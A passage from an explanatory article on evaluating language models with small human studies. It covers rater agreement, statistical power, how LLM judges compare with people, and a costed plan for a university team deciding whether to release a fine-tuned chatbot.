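| Whether each answer was correct, 1 to 5 | 0.959 |
| Whether it suited the user's state, 1 to 5 | 0.884 |
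| Which answer won | 0.551 |

The high agreement on correctness mostly reflects that raters gave nearly every answer close to full marks, with average scores between 4.7 and 5.0 for every model and condition. Agreement was only moderate on which answer won, and all of the study's main results depend on that judgment. A study that reported only its highest agreement figure would give a misleading impression of its raters.

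Each of the four models had about 30 pairs per comparison. With 30 independent decisive judgments, a test has a 90% chance of detecting a preference only if the true preference is at least about 80%. Adding the description improved the estimated result for all four models in both formats tested, but only three of the eight results were significant. When the four models are pooled, answers produced with the description and instructions on how to adapt won 68% on average over about 120 pairs, which is roughly four standard errors above one half if the pairs are independent.

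Arroyo Gallego and colleagues then tested whether the correct description worked better than one of a different state. None of the eight results was significant, so the benefit might come from any instruction to adapt rather than from the information about the user. They describe the result as a failure to detect a difference, not as evidence that there is none. They acknowledge that they did no power analysis beforehand, and they plan a larger study in which both raters judge every pair.

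The other example is a check on an LLM judge. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared stories that models wrote from a full set of instructions with stories they wrote as the instructions arrived one at a time. One person judged each of 30 pairs, and the researchers compared those verdicts with the LLM's.

| Question | Agreement | Weighted kappa | 95% interval for agreement |
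|---|---|---|---|
| Which story follows the instructions better? | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 0.544 | 46 to 78% |
| Which story is better written? | 40.0% (12 of 30) | 0.078 | 25 to 58% |

Random guessing among three verdicts (first story, second story or tie) would agree with people about a third of the time. Thirty pairs are enough to show that the judge did better than guessing on instructions, and that it is very unlikely to agree with people 80% of the time on quality, a figure one might otherwise have borrowed from MT-Bench. But 30 pairs can't show that a judge is good, because one with 63% agreement could be barely useful or close to the best available. Estimating agreement of around 80% to within five points takes about 250 pairs.

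The 40% figure also doesn't show that the judge was at fault, because other people may not have matched that one person's taste any better. Three volunteers who scored 100 stories for the same study agreed very little on the five aspects of quality, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.04 and 0.23.

Averaging those volunteers' scores still gave a clear result for the largest effect. Stories written from full instructions scored higher on structure in 35 of 50 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in five. Small human tests can therefore provide evidence of a large average difference even when individual verdicts are unreliable. They provide much weaker evidence that a difference is small or absent, or that an automated judge can replace people.

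### A plan for a small team

Suppose a university group has fine-tuned a chatbot and wants to know whether people prefer it to the previous version. The group will release the new model if people who pick a side choose it at least 60% of the time, which is 0.10 above an even split. By the earlier formula, this takes 263 independent decisive judgments. Each comparison takes five minutes and costs $2.10.

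The group first uses an LLM judge to choose among its checkpoints. It then freezes the chosen model, the old model and their settings, and saves both models' answers to a new set of prompts.

The group then runs a pilot in which five people each judge ten pairs, mainly to find confusing instructions and to measure how long the work takes and how often raters call a tie. Suppose 10 of the 50 comparisons are ties and the new model wins 24 of the other 40. The 95% interval for its share of those 40 is 45 to 74%, which is too wide to use for planning the main test, so the group keeps the margin it chose beforehand. The interval for the tie rate is 11 to 33%, so it is prudent to plan for 30%.

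In the main test, 20 held-out raters each compare the two models directly on 25 prompts, and no two raters get the same prompt. This gives 500 judgments. With 30% ties, 350 are decisive, or 17.5 per rater. If the within-rater correlation is 0.02, these are equivalent to 350 / (1 + 16.5 × 0.02) = 263 independent judgments, which is the number required.

To get several verdicts on some pairs, the group also picks 100 of the 500 at random and has another held-out rater and one of the raters who supplied the training data judge each one. Each held-out rater also sees two earlier pairs again with the sides swapped.

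| Part of the test | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | $105 |
| Main test with held-out raters | 500 | $1,050 |
| Second held-out verdicts on 100 pairs | 100 | $210 |
| Training raters' verdicts on the same 100 pairs | 100 | $210 |
| Repeated pairs with sides swapped | 40 | $84 |
| Total | 790 | $1,659 |

Screening and the recruitment site's fees are extra costs. A group that trained its model on public data has no training raters, so it can leave out their part.

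The extra verdicts can identify only serious problems. With 100 shared pairs, the group can measure agreement between held-out raters to within about nine percentage points. If the training raters favour the new model more than the held-out raters do, the group can reliably detect the gap only if it is at least about 17 points. These verdicts shouldn't be included in the main win rate, because they would give the 100 shared pairs more weight than the others.

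An LLM judge from a different developer can then compare the same 500 pairs in both orders for about $12 at AlpacaFarm's prices. This shows how well the judge agrees with people on the group's own prompts, but only its verdicts on additional prompts can make the human result more precise. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.6 with people's and it judges another 2,000 pairs, the weighted correction narrows the confidence interval by up to 16%. The gain will be smaller if much of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 raters. The group should report the human result first and decide in advance which result will determine the release.

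Suppose the main test ends with 208 wins, 142 losses and 150 ties. The new model won 59.4% of decisive judgments, with a 95% interval from about 53 to 65% after allowing for within-rater correlation. Counting ties as half a win gives a win rate of 56.6%. The group has good evidence that people similar to its raters prefer the new model, but it can't tell whether the true preference reaches the 60% it had hoped for. The result is good enough if the rule is to release any model that is clearly preferred, but if the group needs 60%, it has to collect more judgments or accept the uncertainty.

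Along with a completed evaluation datasheet, the group should publish:

- the number of checkpoints it tried and how it chose among them
- wins, ties and losses as separate counts, for held-out and training raters
- the confidence interval and the margin that the test was designed to detect
- the settings and prompts it used for both models
- the saved answers and every individual verdict, with raters' names replaced by codes
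- the judge's exact version, its instructions and its own win rate for the new model.

Publishing most of this takes almost no extra work, since the group has to record it anyway to run the test. The prompts may be the exception if they come from real users. In that case, the group can write or license a smaller public set and report the results on both sets.
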